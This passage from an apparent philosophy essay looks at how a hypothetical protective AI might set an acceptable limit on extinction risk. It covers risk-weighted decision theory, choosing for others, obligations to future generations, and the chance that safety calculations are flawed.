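Thoma (2022) gives an example of risk aversion that diminishing value can't explain in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*. An automated rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it is certain to save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The third life is worth as much as the first, so the gamble has the higher expected value, at 1.5 lives. Thoma thinks many people would choose the certain rescue, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. She finds that choice even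 harder to object to if the chance of saving three is only 34%, although the gamble would still save slightly more people on average.

Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, describes a theory that allows this second kind of caution. If a gamble has two possible outcomes and p is the chance of the better one, its value is:

value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

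The function r represents the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected value. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of a gain counts as 25%, so the risky rescue is worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 lives, less than the certain rescue.

With more than two outcomes, the person starts with the value of the worst one and adds each further gain multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of getting at least that much. In Buchak's example, someone with a dull job worth 4 considers joining a start-up. The new job is sure to be worth at least 1. It has an 80% chance of being worth 3 more than that, a 30% chance of a further 2, and a 1% chance of a further 1. Its expected value is 4.01, slightly more than the dull job's. With r(p) = p², it is worth only about 3.10, so the person should keep the dull job.

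Buchak defends such attitudes by arguing that knowing how good and how likely the outcomes are doesn't settle how to combine them. A probability-weighted average is one method, but she sees no special reason to require it. The rescue, for example, saves either three people or nobody, so its average of 1.5 lives isn't a possible result.

A defender of expected value can reply from the perspective of the people waiting. If the team goes to the second accident, three people each have a 50% chance of living. Sending it to the first accident would save one person for certain, but take that chance away from all three. It isn't obvious why living or dying together should make those three count for less.

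Maximising expected value has its own well-known problem, called fanaticism. If there is no upper limit on how good the future could be, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a good enough future beats any certain good. In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk defends a form of fanaticism limited to rescues, which he thinks is compatible with some kinds of risk aversion. Squaring the probabilities doesn't avoid the problem, because although the future would have to be another trillion times better, some finite future would still be good enough.

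### How far risk weighting moves the limit

Suppose extinction is worth 0, the present is worth 1 and a successful project would raise that to 1.01. If q is the chance of extinction, someone who maximises expected value accepts the project as long as (1 − q) × 1.01 is at least 1, so the highest risk of extinction they accept is 0.99%.

With r(p) = p², the condition becomes (1 − q)² × 1.01 ≥ 1, and the limit falls to 0.50%. More generally, if r(p) = p^k, the limit is 1 − 1.01^(−1/k). For small gains this is roughly the expected-value limit divided by k.

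| Value of success (present = 1) | Expected value (k = 1) | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 29% | 13% | 6.7% |
| 1.01 | 0.99% | 0.50% | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| 1.0001 | 0.010% | 0.005% | 0.002% | 0.001% |

A k of 10 is extreme. Someone with a k that high would rather see one rare bird for certain than take an even chance of seeing 100, even if she enjoyed every bird equally. Yet raising k from 1 to 10 tightens the limit only about tenfold in the lower two rows, while valuing success at 1.0001 instead of 1.01 tightens it a hundredfold.

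People can easily disagree that much about the values. If someone counts Kent's 10^17 future lives in the loss from extinction, and the project benefits only people now alive, that loss grows about 12 million times while the benefit stays the same. The expected-value limit in the middle row then falls from about 1% to just under one in a billion.

The same is true of the test project. Its risk of extinction is so small that Buchak's formula multiplies the expected harm of $82 million by about k, so the $1 billion benefit outweighs the harm unless k is above 12. Someone cautious enough to have a k of 12 would take three cents for certain over an even chance of $100, however little she needed the money.

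Risk weighting has a much larger effect when the benefit is unlikely. Suppose the test project had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing $1 trillion, instead of a certain $1 billion. The expected benefit would be the same, so someone who maximised expected value would still approve. With k = 2, the chance of success counts as one in a million, so the weighted benefit falls to $1 million, while the weighted harm doubles to $164 million. A protective AI that used this weighting would approve dependable projects and ban much speculative research, even where the danger and the average benefit were identical.

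It also wouldn't treat extinction as special among unlikely disasters. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing 8.2 billion people and a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8.2 million have the same expected deaths, and k multiplies both by about the same amount. When Kent appealed to risk aversion, he was comparing extinction with deaths that were certain, and the weighting does affect that comparison. Anyone who thinks the loss of everybody is much worse than a thousand times the loss of 8.2 million has to include that in the values assigned to outcomes.

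### Choosing for other people

A person deciding about her own life can use her own attitude to risk, but a protective AI decides for everybody, and the people it protects disagree about how much risk to accept.

Buchak counts a very wide range of attitudes to risk as rational, meaning consistent, and a somewhat narrower range as reasonable. A woman who never leaves home because she might have a car accident is consistent, but she puts too much weight on the worst case to be reasonable. Buchak thinks we can recognise clear examples of reasonable and unreasonable attitudes without being able to draw an exact line between them.

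When someone chooses for another person, Buchak's rule is to follow that person's attitude to risk if it is known, and otherwise to assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. She contrasts this with buying ice cream for an acquaintance, where most people's preference for chocolate is reason enough to buy it, even though a sizeable minority would rather have vanilla. She thinks most people's willingness to accept a dangerous gamble isn't reason enough to gamble with the acquaintance's safety when a sizeable minority would refuse.

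Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, supports part of this with a case about eight climbers roped together. Their leader must quickly decide whether to cross a dangerous stretch, where a fall would badly injure them all. The climbers agree on the odds and on how good reaching the summit would be, but five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back.

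Pettigrew also thinks Buchak's rule is too strict. Under it, even a one-in-a-million chance that the acquaintance was very cautious would rule out the gamble. He thinks a government may build nuclear power stations even if some reasonable citizens find the danger too great. He would give cautious people extra weight without letting the most cautious decide for everyone, for example by taking a weighted average of everybody's risk functions.

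Suppose the five bolder climbers maximise expected value, the three cautious ones have k = 3, and they are judging the project that raises the value of the world by 1%. Counting everyone equally gives a limit on extinction risk of 0.57%. Counting each cautious climber twice gives 0.48%, and using k = 3 for all eight gives 0.33%. The choice of rule matters, but even the lowest limit is about a third of the 0.99% that maximising expected value would allow.

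Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that people acting for others should adopt those others' attitudes to risk, unless they are legal proxies or elected representatives. If a person's caution is only her judgement about how to pursue her goals, somebody looking after her interests has little reason to share it. They also report that Buchak concedes that the cautious default seems unprincipled. That default gives more weight to the complaint "you took too much risk with my life" than to the complaint "you took too little".

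They think a duty not to expose people to serious danger without consent explains the climbing case more naturally. It also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky operation that is likely to help a patient who has agreed to it, without finding out how cautious the patient is in general, and why nobody objects to a raffle ticket as a present, even though the recipient might have preferred the cash. Pettigrew's rule would have ruled out presents like this, so he had to restrict it to choices that could cause harm.

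Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's explanation is convincing for the climbers, but it doesn't help a protective AI much, because it still leaves open how large a risk people may face without consent.

When people differ in their attitudes to risk, maximising total wellbeing can also go against everybody's wishes. In an example of Pettigrew's, either Ann or Bob must take a gamble on a coin toss, which gives 12 units of wellbeing on heads and −8 on tails. Bob gets 0 if Ann takes it, and Ann gets 1 if Bob does. Ann maximises expected value, so she wants the gamble, which is worth 2 to her. Bob is slightly cautious, with k = 1.4, and the gamble is worth about −0.4 to him, so he also wants Ann to take it. But total wellbeing is one unit higher if Bob takes it, whichever way the coin lands, so an AI that maximised the total would overrule them both, regardless of its own attitude to risk.

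Pettigrew concludes that this is no special objection to risk weighting. Buchak's wider theory holds that rational people who didn't know their place in society would be cautious, and so would give extra weight to the worst off. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, makes the related objection that Buchak's method can recommend choices that everyone opposes, and even choices that are certain to produce a worse distribution. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, calls two of the method's assumptions untenable. Buchak is still working on the theory, and her abstract for a July 2026 talk (Buchak 2026) again closely links risky choices for one person to how benefits and burdens are shared among many.

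### When the worst outcome is survival

Risk aversion makes the AI stricter about extinction only if extinction is the worst possible outcome. But humanity might survive into a worse future, such as a billion years in which a small oligarchy enslaves nearly everyone.

Pettigrew builds a model around this fear. He assumes a long, happy future is worth 10^19 units, a long, miserable one −10^19, and extinction within a century close to nothing. The happy future has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the miserable one 1 in 10 million. Most of the remaining probability goes to middling futures worth far less than the happy one. A donor can give to a charity that makes extinction slightly less likely or to one that works for a painless end to humanity.

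Expected value clearly favours survival, because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one. But Pettigrew finds that a donor with k = 1.5 should pay for the painless end, because risk weighting gives much less weight to unlikely good outcomes. The happy future gets a weight of (1/100,000)^1.5, or about 3 in 100 million. The miserable future gets about 15 in 100 million, nearly five times as much.

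A k of 1.5 represents only moderate caution. It would lead a birdwatcher to prefer 35 birds for certain to an even chance of 100. Pettigrew thinks most people are cautious and that choices made for others should lean towards the cautious, so he suggests that even a bold donor might have to help end humanity.

He doesn't endorse this. He expects many readers to treat it as proof that something is wrong with longtermists' values or with judging acts by their consequences, but he remains agnostic. His result holds at k = 1.5 for any starting probability of extinction, but it is sensitive to other assumptions. If art, science and other achievements made the happy future more than 2.5 times as good, a donor with k = 1.5 would support survival again. The donor would also return to supporting survival fairly quickly if both charities spent some of their money on improving whatever future there is.

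Kowalczyk and Venkatesh object to the practical advice. They argue that a donor who fears a miserable future can work directly against permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming. However cautious the donor is, shifting probability from miserable futures to good or middling ones is always better than shifting the same amount to extinction. They also doubt that extinction could be painless. Voluntary extinction would require everyone to stop having children, so any realistic attempt would probably use something like war, engineered disease or dangerous AI. If the attempt failed, it could leave the survivors in the kind of future the donor feared.

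This is a strong reason to count permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe and include it in a protective AI's risk limit. An AI told to be cautious, but not about which outcomes, might tolerate extinction to avoid permanent tyranny.

Future people cause a further problem for anyone who wants to follow the risk attitudes of those affected, because the choice may decide which attitudes exist. In another of Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's examples, a woman can have a child in her twenties who has an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and will grow up cautious. Or she can wait and have a different child in her thirties, who is certain to be fairly satisfied but will love risk. If she has the first child, following that child's attitude means she should have waited, and if she waits, following the second child's attitude means she should have taken the gamble.

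Judging each option by the risk attitudes it would create removes the contradiction but gives other strange results. For example, a parent might have to raise a child in a slightly worse place because children there learn to like risk. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, argues that no known way of combining people's risk attitudes gives acceptable results when a choice changes who will exist. Nearly every decision by a protective AI would change who will exist.

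Risk weighting can also make useful abilities look harmful. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a humanity that has decided to die out and knows of another planet, whose future civilisation has a 30% chance of becoming a dystopia worth −100 and a 70% chance of becoming a utopia worth 100. With r(p) = p², that gamble is worth −2, slightly worse than an empty planet. Humanity could wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of working and would let it prevent the civilisation from arising. But waiting is worth −15.5, because the possibility of an empty planet adds a middle outcome, which takes more weight from the utopia than from the dystopia. A protective AI that reasoned in this way might turn down a tool for preventing risks it thought unacceptable.

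### One choice or a thousand

Thoma approaches the choice between the two attitudes by asking whom an AI acts for, a question she calls the moral proxy problem. A self-driving car might act for its owner, in which case it should probably copy her caution or let her set it. If the designers don't know how cautious she is, they could use Buchak's default. But the same designers decide how thousands of other cars will behave. From their position, or a regulator's, what matters is the combined result of all the cars' choices.

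The two positions can give different answers. Suppose the rescue centre faces its choice 100 times, in independent cases. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, and Thoma puts the chance of saving fewer than 100 at less than 0.5%. The cautious choice looked sensible in one emergency, but making it every time would almost certainly save fewer people. Thoma concludes that an AI acting for society should be risk-neutral in each choice, meaning it should maximise expected value.

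She doesn't think this settles which position the designers should take. Reasonable people differ about risk, and letting each owner choose a setting respects that. Owners may also feel responsible for what their cars do, and could find it hard to live with a decision they would never have made. But these considerations hardly apply to a protective AI, because it makes many choices for everybody and can't use a different setting for each person when the risk is extinction.

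So Thoma's reasoning seems to make the protective AI risk-neutral. But it depends on the cases being independent, and they aren't when one loss ends the series. A rescue team that saves nobody on Monday can go out again on Tuesday, but there are no further cases after a project kills everyone.

Suppose each project raises the value of the world by 1% and has a 0.5% chance of causing extinction. Each project increases expected value, so a risk-neutral AI should approve 1,000 of them in a row. If humanity survived them all, the world would be about 21,000 times as good. But the chance of surviving is 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%. The expected value of the world after all 1,000 projects is therefore about 139 times its starting value, even though the chance of extinction is more than 99%.

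Repetition brought the actual result of the rescues close to the average, but it widens the gap between them when the risk is extinction, because a few extremely good outcomes raise the average to a level that almost no world will reach. Thoma was persuaded to ignore the worst case because it almost never happens in the long run, which is no longer true here.

Buchak's kind of caution doesn't reliably help. An AI with k = 2 would refuse these projects because each one exceeds its risk limit of 0.496%. If the risk of each fell to 0.4%, it would approve all 1,000 and leave humanity with less than a 2% chance of survival.

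The other kind of caution works better. If the best possible future is worth only twice the present, no series of projects with a combined extinction risk above 50% is worth it, even to someone who maximises expected value. The AI has to apply this limit to the whole series, though, because a planner who assessed each project separately, resetting the baseline to the present each time, would not notice when the combined risk passed 50%.

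Making many choices doesn't justify risk neutrality about extinction, but the rest of Thoma's argument holds. The AI should still judge a policy by its combined effects, which supports a limit on total risk. It can also be risk-neutral about losses that do average out, such as the delays and wasted money when it bans thousands of projects that would have been harmless.

### Equal risks and shared disasters

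People often want a policy on risk to spread danger fairly and to avoid great disasters. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that these aims can conflict.

Suppose a 2% risk of death is divided between two people. If one of them bears all of it, at most one person dies. If each faces an independent 1% risk, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that both die. The chance that neither dies also rises by 1 in 10,000, so the expected number of deaths stays the same. Somebody who judges policies only by the number of deaths, and still prefers the equal split, must think that a second death adds less harm than the first, whereas somebody who especially wants to avoid disasters thinks it adds more.

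The conflict is easier to see with 100 people and one expected death.

| How the risk falls | Each person's risk | Chance that nobody dies | Chance that all 100 die |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named person will die | 100% for one, zero for the rest | zero | zero |
| Each faces a separate 1% risk | 1% | 37% | practically zero |
| One accident threatens everyone | 1% | 99% | 1% |

Sacrificing a named person is the least fair arrangement and the safest against disaster. Anyone who prefers the separate risks because they are equal, and who weighs extra deaths consistently, must like the shared accident even better. It is just as equal and the most likely to spare everyone, but it is also the only arrangement with a serious chance of killing the whole group.

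A lottery that kills exactly one of 100 people gives everyone the same 1% risk, with no chance of a disaster. Someone who counts only deaths would see no difference between this lottery and choosing the victim by name. The way to resolve Keeney's conflict is therefore to value fairness separately, rather than try to derive it from the number of deaths.

Like the shared accident, the test project exposes everyone equally. Each person on Earth bears a one-in-a-billion risk, so a rule that required only equal exposure would allow it. Moving the project to the remote base would remove the danger to humanity as a whole but concentrate all the risk on 10,000 volunteers. A protective AI that ranked equality of risk above avoiding catastrophe would have to keep the experiment where it could kill everyone.

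### When to avoid the worst case

The most cautious rule is maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In Buchak's terms, maximin gives no weight to any gain that is less than certain. An AI that always followed it would forbid ordinary life, as would an AI with a risk limit of zero.

In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), Cass Sunstein says regulators should normally estimate probabilities and compare costs with benefits. He makes an exception for cases where they can't put any useful probability on an outcome. If one option might then lead to a catastrophe and another would not, he thinks they may reasonably avoid the worst case, as long as they don't have to give up too much to do so.

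By this standard, maximin wouldn't apply to the test project, because the case assumes that the AI's estimate of one in a billion is correct. It might apply to an experiment with an entirely new kind of virus, if nobody could say whether the chance of a pandemic was one in a thousand or one in a trillion. Stopping the experiment would be easy to justify if it were meant only to satisfy curiosity, but harder if it might lead to a vaccine for a disease already killing millions.

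Sunstein has also long warned that precautions carry dangers, which limits how often maximin can help a protective AI. With a risky test of asteroid defences, for example, the worst case is extinction whether the AI allows the test or forbids it. Maximin then gives a tie, so the AI has to rely on whatever rough probabilities it can find.

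## Whether people not yet born count

For a project with a dependable benefit, even extreme risk aversion tightens the limit on acceptable risk by a factor of only about 10, while counting the 10^17 future lives in Kent's estimate can tighten it by a factor of about 12 million.

Nearly everyone thinks it is wrong to bury a poison that will kill people in 300 years. People disagree much more about whether a person loses anything by never existing. If humanity died out tomorrow, never existing is the only loss those 10^17 people could suffer.

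### Tonn's limit

Tonn (2009), in *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, uses three obligations to future people to estimate an acceptable risk of extinction: fairness, humanity's unfinished business, and maintaining options for later generations. The estimates from all three are at or below 10^−20.

None of these obligations is stated as a number. To derive one from fairness, somebody could choose a limit on risk that living people accept and decide how many future people it should protect. For unfinished business or open options, they could decide how long humanity needs to survive and how likely it must be to survive that long.

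Simple calculations with invented inputs show which assumptions matter most. Suppose humanity needs a billion years and should have at most a one-in-a-million chance of failing. The yearly limit is then 10^−15, which is 100,000 times looser than 10^−20. The same chance of failure would give a limit of 10^−20 a year only if humanity needed 100 trillion years, which is more than 10,000 times as long as the Sun will last.

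The number of lives makes more difference. *Preventing the Next Mass Extinction*, a companion paper, generalises its standards from a framework that covers premature, involuntary deaths from environmental risks. Suppose the expected loss from extinction must not exceed one person's one-in-a-million chance of death. If extinction would prevent 10^14 lives (10 billion people a century for a million years), the limit is 10^−20. So a limit that low seems to require either near-certainty of survival or adding together a huge number of future lives. Someone who sees no loss in a life that never begins could reject adding those lives at all.

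The period the limit covers also matters, and Tonn doesn't state it in his summary of the result. The companion paper suggests planning over 1,000 years. If 10^−20 is a yearly limit, it is 100 times looser than Kent's 10^−22. If it covers 1,000 years, each year's share is 10^−23, which is ten times stricter than Kent's. The test project exceeds the limit either way, by a factor of 100 billion if the limit is yearly and 100 trillion if it covers 1,000 years.

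No protective AI could easily meet either version. By the estimate Kent used for the asteroid test, asteroids alone pose a yearly extinction risk at least 100 billion times higher than 10^−20. It is therefore puzzling that the companion paper concludes that humanity already meets the standard for human extinction, though "by chance, not by design". That could be true only if the standard were far looser than 10^−20 or asteroids were far less dangerous than the estimate implies.

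In *Human extinction risk and uncertainty*, Tonn and Stiefel (2014) describe six levels of action for societies when the risk is above the acceptable level, from doing nothing to an extreme war footing in which whole economies are organised around reducing extinction risk. But if the limit is 10^−20, the risk will probably always be above it. A protective AI would still need to know how much freedom and money to give up while trying to reach that limit.

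### What a lasting cut in risk is worth

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, uses a simple model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to value the future. Every century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same chance of extinction, r. Humanity gets a century's value only if it survives that century, so the expected value of the future is:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

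If r is 20%, the future is worth 4v. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Suppose a vaccine programme cuts this century's risk, r, by a fraction f but doesn't affect later centuries. It raises the chance of getting through this century by fr. Getting through is worth v/r, the value of this century plus the expected value of later ones. The programme is therefore worth fr × v/r, or fv.

The programme's value does not depend on r, the risk per century, because a higher r makes the programme more likely to save humanity but also makes humanity more likely to die out soon afterwards. If v is the value of one century, halving this century's risk gains half of v, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Removing all of this century's risk gains only v, however long the future could be.

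Thorstad uses this result against people who think existential risk is very high and conclude that reducing it has astronomical value. In this model, cutting the risk by a given fraction is no more valuable when the risk is high, and cutting it by a fixed amount is less valuable. Removing a tenth of a percentage point gains 0.005v when the risk is 20% a century, and 100 times as much when it is 0.2%.

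A protective AI with a permanent limit would lower r in every century. Suppose it reduces background risk from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 100,000, or from about 1% to 0.1% a century. Expected survival time rises from 10,000 years to 100,000, and the future's value rises from 99v to 999v, a gain of 900v. The same tenfold cut in this century alone would add 0.9v, a thousandth as much.

Mistakes in the limit work the same way. If a government loosened the stricter limit to 1 in 10,000 a year for one century and then restored it, the expected loss would be about 9v. If nobody ever restored it, the loss would be 900v. The ability to correct the limit is therefore very valuable, provided later generations use it well.

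The model also implies that if 10 billion people live in each century, the test project's one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction amounts to an expected loss of 10/r lives.

| Background risk per century | Expected lives lost through the test project | Cost at $10 million each | Result against $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | $500 million | allowed |
| 1% | 1,000 | $10 billion | forbidden by a factor of 10 |
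| 0.1% | 10,000 | $100 billion | forbidden by a factor of 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 million | $1,000 trillion | forbidden by a factor of a million |

Someone who expects humanity to die out within a few centuries should allow the project, because there isn't much future to lose. As the AI makes the rest of life safer, the same project becomes unacceptable, so an AI that counted future lives this way would have to get stricter about individual projects as its work succeeded.

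### Where the model could fail

The gain of 900v depends on the AI keeping the risk down for as long as humanity lasts. Goertzel's AI would hand over control within 200 years. If the risk then returned to its old level, even eliminating it for those two centuries would gain only 2v. Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today will still exist, or have successors, millions of years from now.

An AI might last longer than a human institution. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that this century might lock in values and institutions that shape civilisation's course indefinitely. If so, a reduction in risk could be permanent, but a tyranny could be too.

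Risk may also fall without any permanent guardian. Many people who think today's risk is high expect humanity to learn to manage its new technologies and then become much safer. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Suppose the risk is 20% a century during the dangerous period and 0.1% afterwards. Cutting this century's risk alone by a tenth gains about 16v if the danger lasts two centuries, 2.8v if it lasts ten and 0.4v if it lasts twenty. A single safety measure can therefore be worth far more than v, but only if the danger ends soon.

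Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably false. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to him, argues that a benign world authority or space settlements might secure humanity's survival, and that a 5–10% chance of this is enough to defeat his argument. The arithmetic supports the reply if such safety is possible, because a 5% chance of a future worth 999v is worth about 50v, more than ten times the 4v humanity can expect if the risk stays at 20%. A protective AI would be one attempt to achieve that safety.

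The value of a century may not stay constant either. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of Thorstad's paper, lets it grow. If the tenth century from now is ten times as good as this one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains 0.5v at a risk of 20% and 50v at 0.2%. If the tenth century is 100 times as good, the gains are 4.5v and 49,950v. Growth strengthens the case for reducing risk, especially for people who think the risk is low.

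A strict limit could also lower v. Under the model, the AI should accept restrictions that make every century almost 90% worse if they make humanity last ten times as long. Few people would want to live under those restrictions, and the model gives their objection no extra weight for being about their own lives. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that how much weight to put on extinction risk may depend on exactly how good survival is.

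Economists often discount future benefits because humanity may not be around to enjoy them. *Extinction risk and longtermism* notes that the Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction for this purpose. At that rate, benefits in 1,000 years count 37% as much as benefits today. If the AI held the risk at 1 in 100,000 a year, they would count 99% as much. An AI that used the Stern Review's rate to choose its limit would therefore undervalue the people its limit could save.

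### Staking one life and staking humanity

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, the German-American philosopher Hans Jonas argued, without adding up lives, that people may stake their own lives but never humanity's existence. He held that humanity never has a right to suicide, even if an individual sometimes may.

*La Última Frontera de La Filosofía* (2025) explains why Jonas thought older ethics inadequate. By his account, philosophers from Aristotle to Kant assumed that the human condition was fixed, that actions affected only what was near in space and time, and that people couldn't seriously damage nature. Modern technology has made all three assumptions false.

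Jonas accepted that a statesman might gamble a nation's existence to escape an unbearable evil, but not to improve lives that were already tolerable. A protective AI could use the same distinction to allow a risky test of asteroid defences and forbid the test project, whose only benefit is money. But Jonas's rule has no threshold, so taken literally it could forbid even helping someone across a road.

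The rule also needs a reason why humanity must exist. *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, a dissertation on Jonas, concludes that his argument for humanity's existence is untenable. It still defends the duty to keep humanity in existence and claims to overcome some of the difficulties in his argument.

Suppose everyone alive agreed to let humanity die out. They would stop having children, wait until the youngest person was old enough to consent, and then take a painless pill. By Feinberg's account of consent, nobody who died would be wronged. The people who would otherwise have been born would never exist, so it is hard to see how they could have a complaint.

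Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020) that human extinction would wrong past generations. Many of them sacrificed their lives, health or livelihoods for posterity, and extinction would make those sacrifices less worthwhile.

This argument is plausible for someone who worked for a future that she knew she would never see. It is weaker for parents who went hungry to feed their children, because those children were fed. Even where the dead have a claim, it would have to be very strong to require living people to have children they don't want. The argument also gives little support to a limit like 10^−20, because the number of past people doesn't grow with the length of the future, and some of them might have accepted a one-in-a-billion risk for a large enough benefit.

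People who hold the opposing view, that nobody is wronged by never existing, can still think extinction terrible, because an outcome can be bad even if no particular person can complain about it. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. He thought the second many times worse because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives and end art and science.

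These views imply different rules for a protective AI. If extinction is wrong only because it kills people against their will, 8.2 billion valid signatures would be enough for the AI to permit the test project, but if Jonas is right, no number would be.

### What the living owe to later generations

Kumar (2018), in *Risking Future Generations*, applies Scanlon's contractualism to another of Parfit's cases. A community buries nuclear waste because this raises its standard of living over the next century. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that gives thousands of people a disease that kills them at about 40.

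The choice of energy policy also affected which people were born, and the victims would never have existed under the safer policy. Their lives are short but worth living, so it is hard to say that the riskier policy made them worse off, even though they seem to have an obvious complaint. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

Kumar answers that a risk concerns a kind of person in a kind of situation, judged by the evidence available at the time of the choice. In his example, doctors tell a couple to take a drug for six months before conceiving, to avoid a mutation that can cause severe birth defects. The couple ignore the advice and have a healthy child, but they still put their child at risk, even though nobody could have known which child it would be. Similarly, the community can put people in the far future at risk without knowing who they will be. Anyone in their position would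 have a strong reason to reject a policy that might kill them at 40, and the community's slightly higher standard of living is a weak reason to keep it.

Parfit suggested that someone in this position might waive any right not to be born with such a disease, because he was glad to exist. Kumar replies that being glad that a choice was made doesn't make it permissible. The victims can accept that they owe their lives to the policy and still blame the people who chose it for giving so little weight to the lives of whoever came later.

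Kumar also thinks it important that the living owe this duty to people, because duties to other people normally take priority over other reasons for acting. If protecting the future were only a general good cause, a politician could more easily say that the jobs of living workers came first.

His account protects later generations from being harmed, but not from never being born, because he doesn't count an interest in existing as a reason. He adds in a footnote that a policy that endangers future people is still wrong if those people never exist, though nobody has been wronged. On this view, an extinction tomorrow would wrong only the 8.2 billion people it killed. A machine that might kill everyone in 300 years would be different, because its victims would be people alive then, and people in their position could object to it now.

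Under contractualism, future people can count fully without changing the limit very much, because contractualists don't add different people's complaints together. A thousand generations that each face a one-in-a-million yearly risk have no stronger complaint than one generation does. Later people could still reject a schedule that exposed them to much greater danger in exchange for small benefits to the living. But the enormous tightening of the limit in Kent's calculation comes from adding up future people's lives, which contractualism doesn't allow.

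### Who could speak for them

People not yet born can't answer a survey, vote or sign a consent form, so somebody else would have to represent them.

Experts who compare risks can give later generations the same protection that living people receive, but comparing a risk with one that people already accept cannot show whether never existing is a loss.

Cost-benefit analysis also has difficulty counting future people, because they have no money. Shulman and Thornley include them only to the extent that living people are willing to pay to protect them. An analyst could instead assign every future life the same monetary value as a present one, but would then have to guess how many future lives there will be.

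Democracies could reserve seats in a citizens' assembly for guardians of future people. In the earlier example of five voters, adding two guardians who want a limit of 10^−10 would move the median from 10^−8 to 10^−10. But somebody has to decide how many guardians to appoint. If each of Kent's 10^17 future lives had a vote, living people would together have about one vote in 12 million.

The guardians would also have to guess what future people want. People alive in 2400 might be grateful for a strict limit because humanity might have died out without it, or they might resent it if it had prevented research that would have cured their diseases.

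Individual consent can't represent future people. A guardian with the power to refuse for them could block every project that carried any risk of extinction, just as one living objector could. Kumar's method of asking what a person in their position could reasonably reject is more workable, but it relies on reasons that others attribute to them, not on anyone's actual agreement.

Yudkowsky's AI would extrapolate the wishes of living people. It would protect later generations if living people, with better information and more reflection, wanted it to. The programmers could try to include future people's wishes, but the limit on risk would affect who is born and how they feel about danger. People who grew up under any given limit could then approve of it, so the AI couldn't use their approval to choose between limits.

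## Whether anyone can check that a risk is below the limit

Every limit considered so far, from Compton's three in a million to Kent's 10^−22, is useful only if somebody can tell which projects exceed it. The verdicts on the test project depend on the assumption that its risk is one in a billion. Nobody could confirm that figure by experiment, since a billion trials would probably include one that killed everyone. It has to be supported by an argument, which may be wrong.

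### When the safety argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the argument behind it is sound. Let c be the calculated risk, f the chance that the argument is flawed, and u the risk if it is flawed. Then:

total risk = (1 − f) × c + f × u

Suppose physicists calculate a risk of 10^−15, roughly Kent's limit when he counts only living people. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-million risk of extinction in that case, then f × u is 10^−9, which makes the total risk about a million times the calculated figure.

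A smaller c would hardly change this, because almost all of the risk comes from the chance of a mistake. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking in Oxford, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at CERN's Large Hadron Collider below 10^−40. Even if his estimate were zero, the total would still depend on f and u.

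Ord and his co-authors use an example with a calculated risk of one in a billion, the same as the test project's. They set both f and u at one in a thousand, which gives a total risk of just over one in a million. With those figures, the test project's expected harm would be about a thousand times greater, and the project would fail the cost-benefit test it easily passed before.

The chance that a risk calculation contains an error may be higher than one in a thousand. A study of medical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospitals get 1–2% of drug doses wrong, although the arithmetic is simple and lives depend on it. One of the main safety papers on the Brookhaven collider took about 30 steps to reach its conclusion. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error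 somewhere in the argument would be 0.3%.

Errors can also enter before the calculation begins. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out reactions involving one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years without knowing that radioactivity heats the planet from inside, and checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the omission.

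The hardest number to estimate is u. It is close to the risk that someone would assign if the safety argument had never been written, and reasonable people could put it at one in a thousand or one in a million. Many flaws in safety arguments are also harmless. In 2005, when the Brookhaven collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that its safety argument had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without accounting for nobody being able to observe a destroyed Earth. After they corrected the mistake, they still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year.

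Ord and colleagues argue that when the estimated risk is almost zero, extra uncertainty is more likely to raise it than lower it, because nearly any other figure is higher. They add that even a reader who gives this argument only a 10% chance of being right should raise an estimate of 10^−9 to about 10^−7.

### How people estimate existential risk

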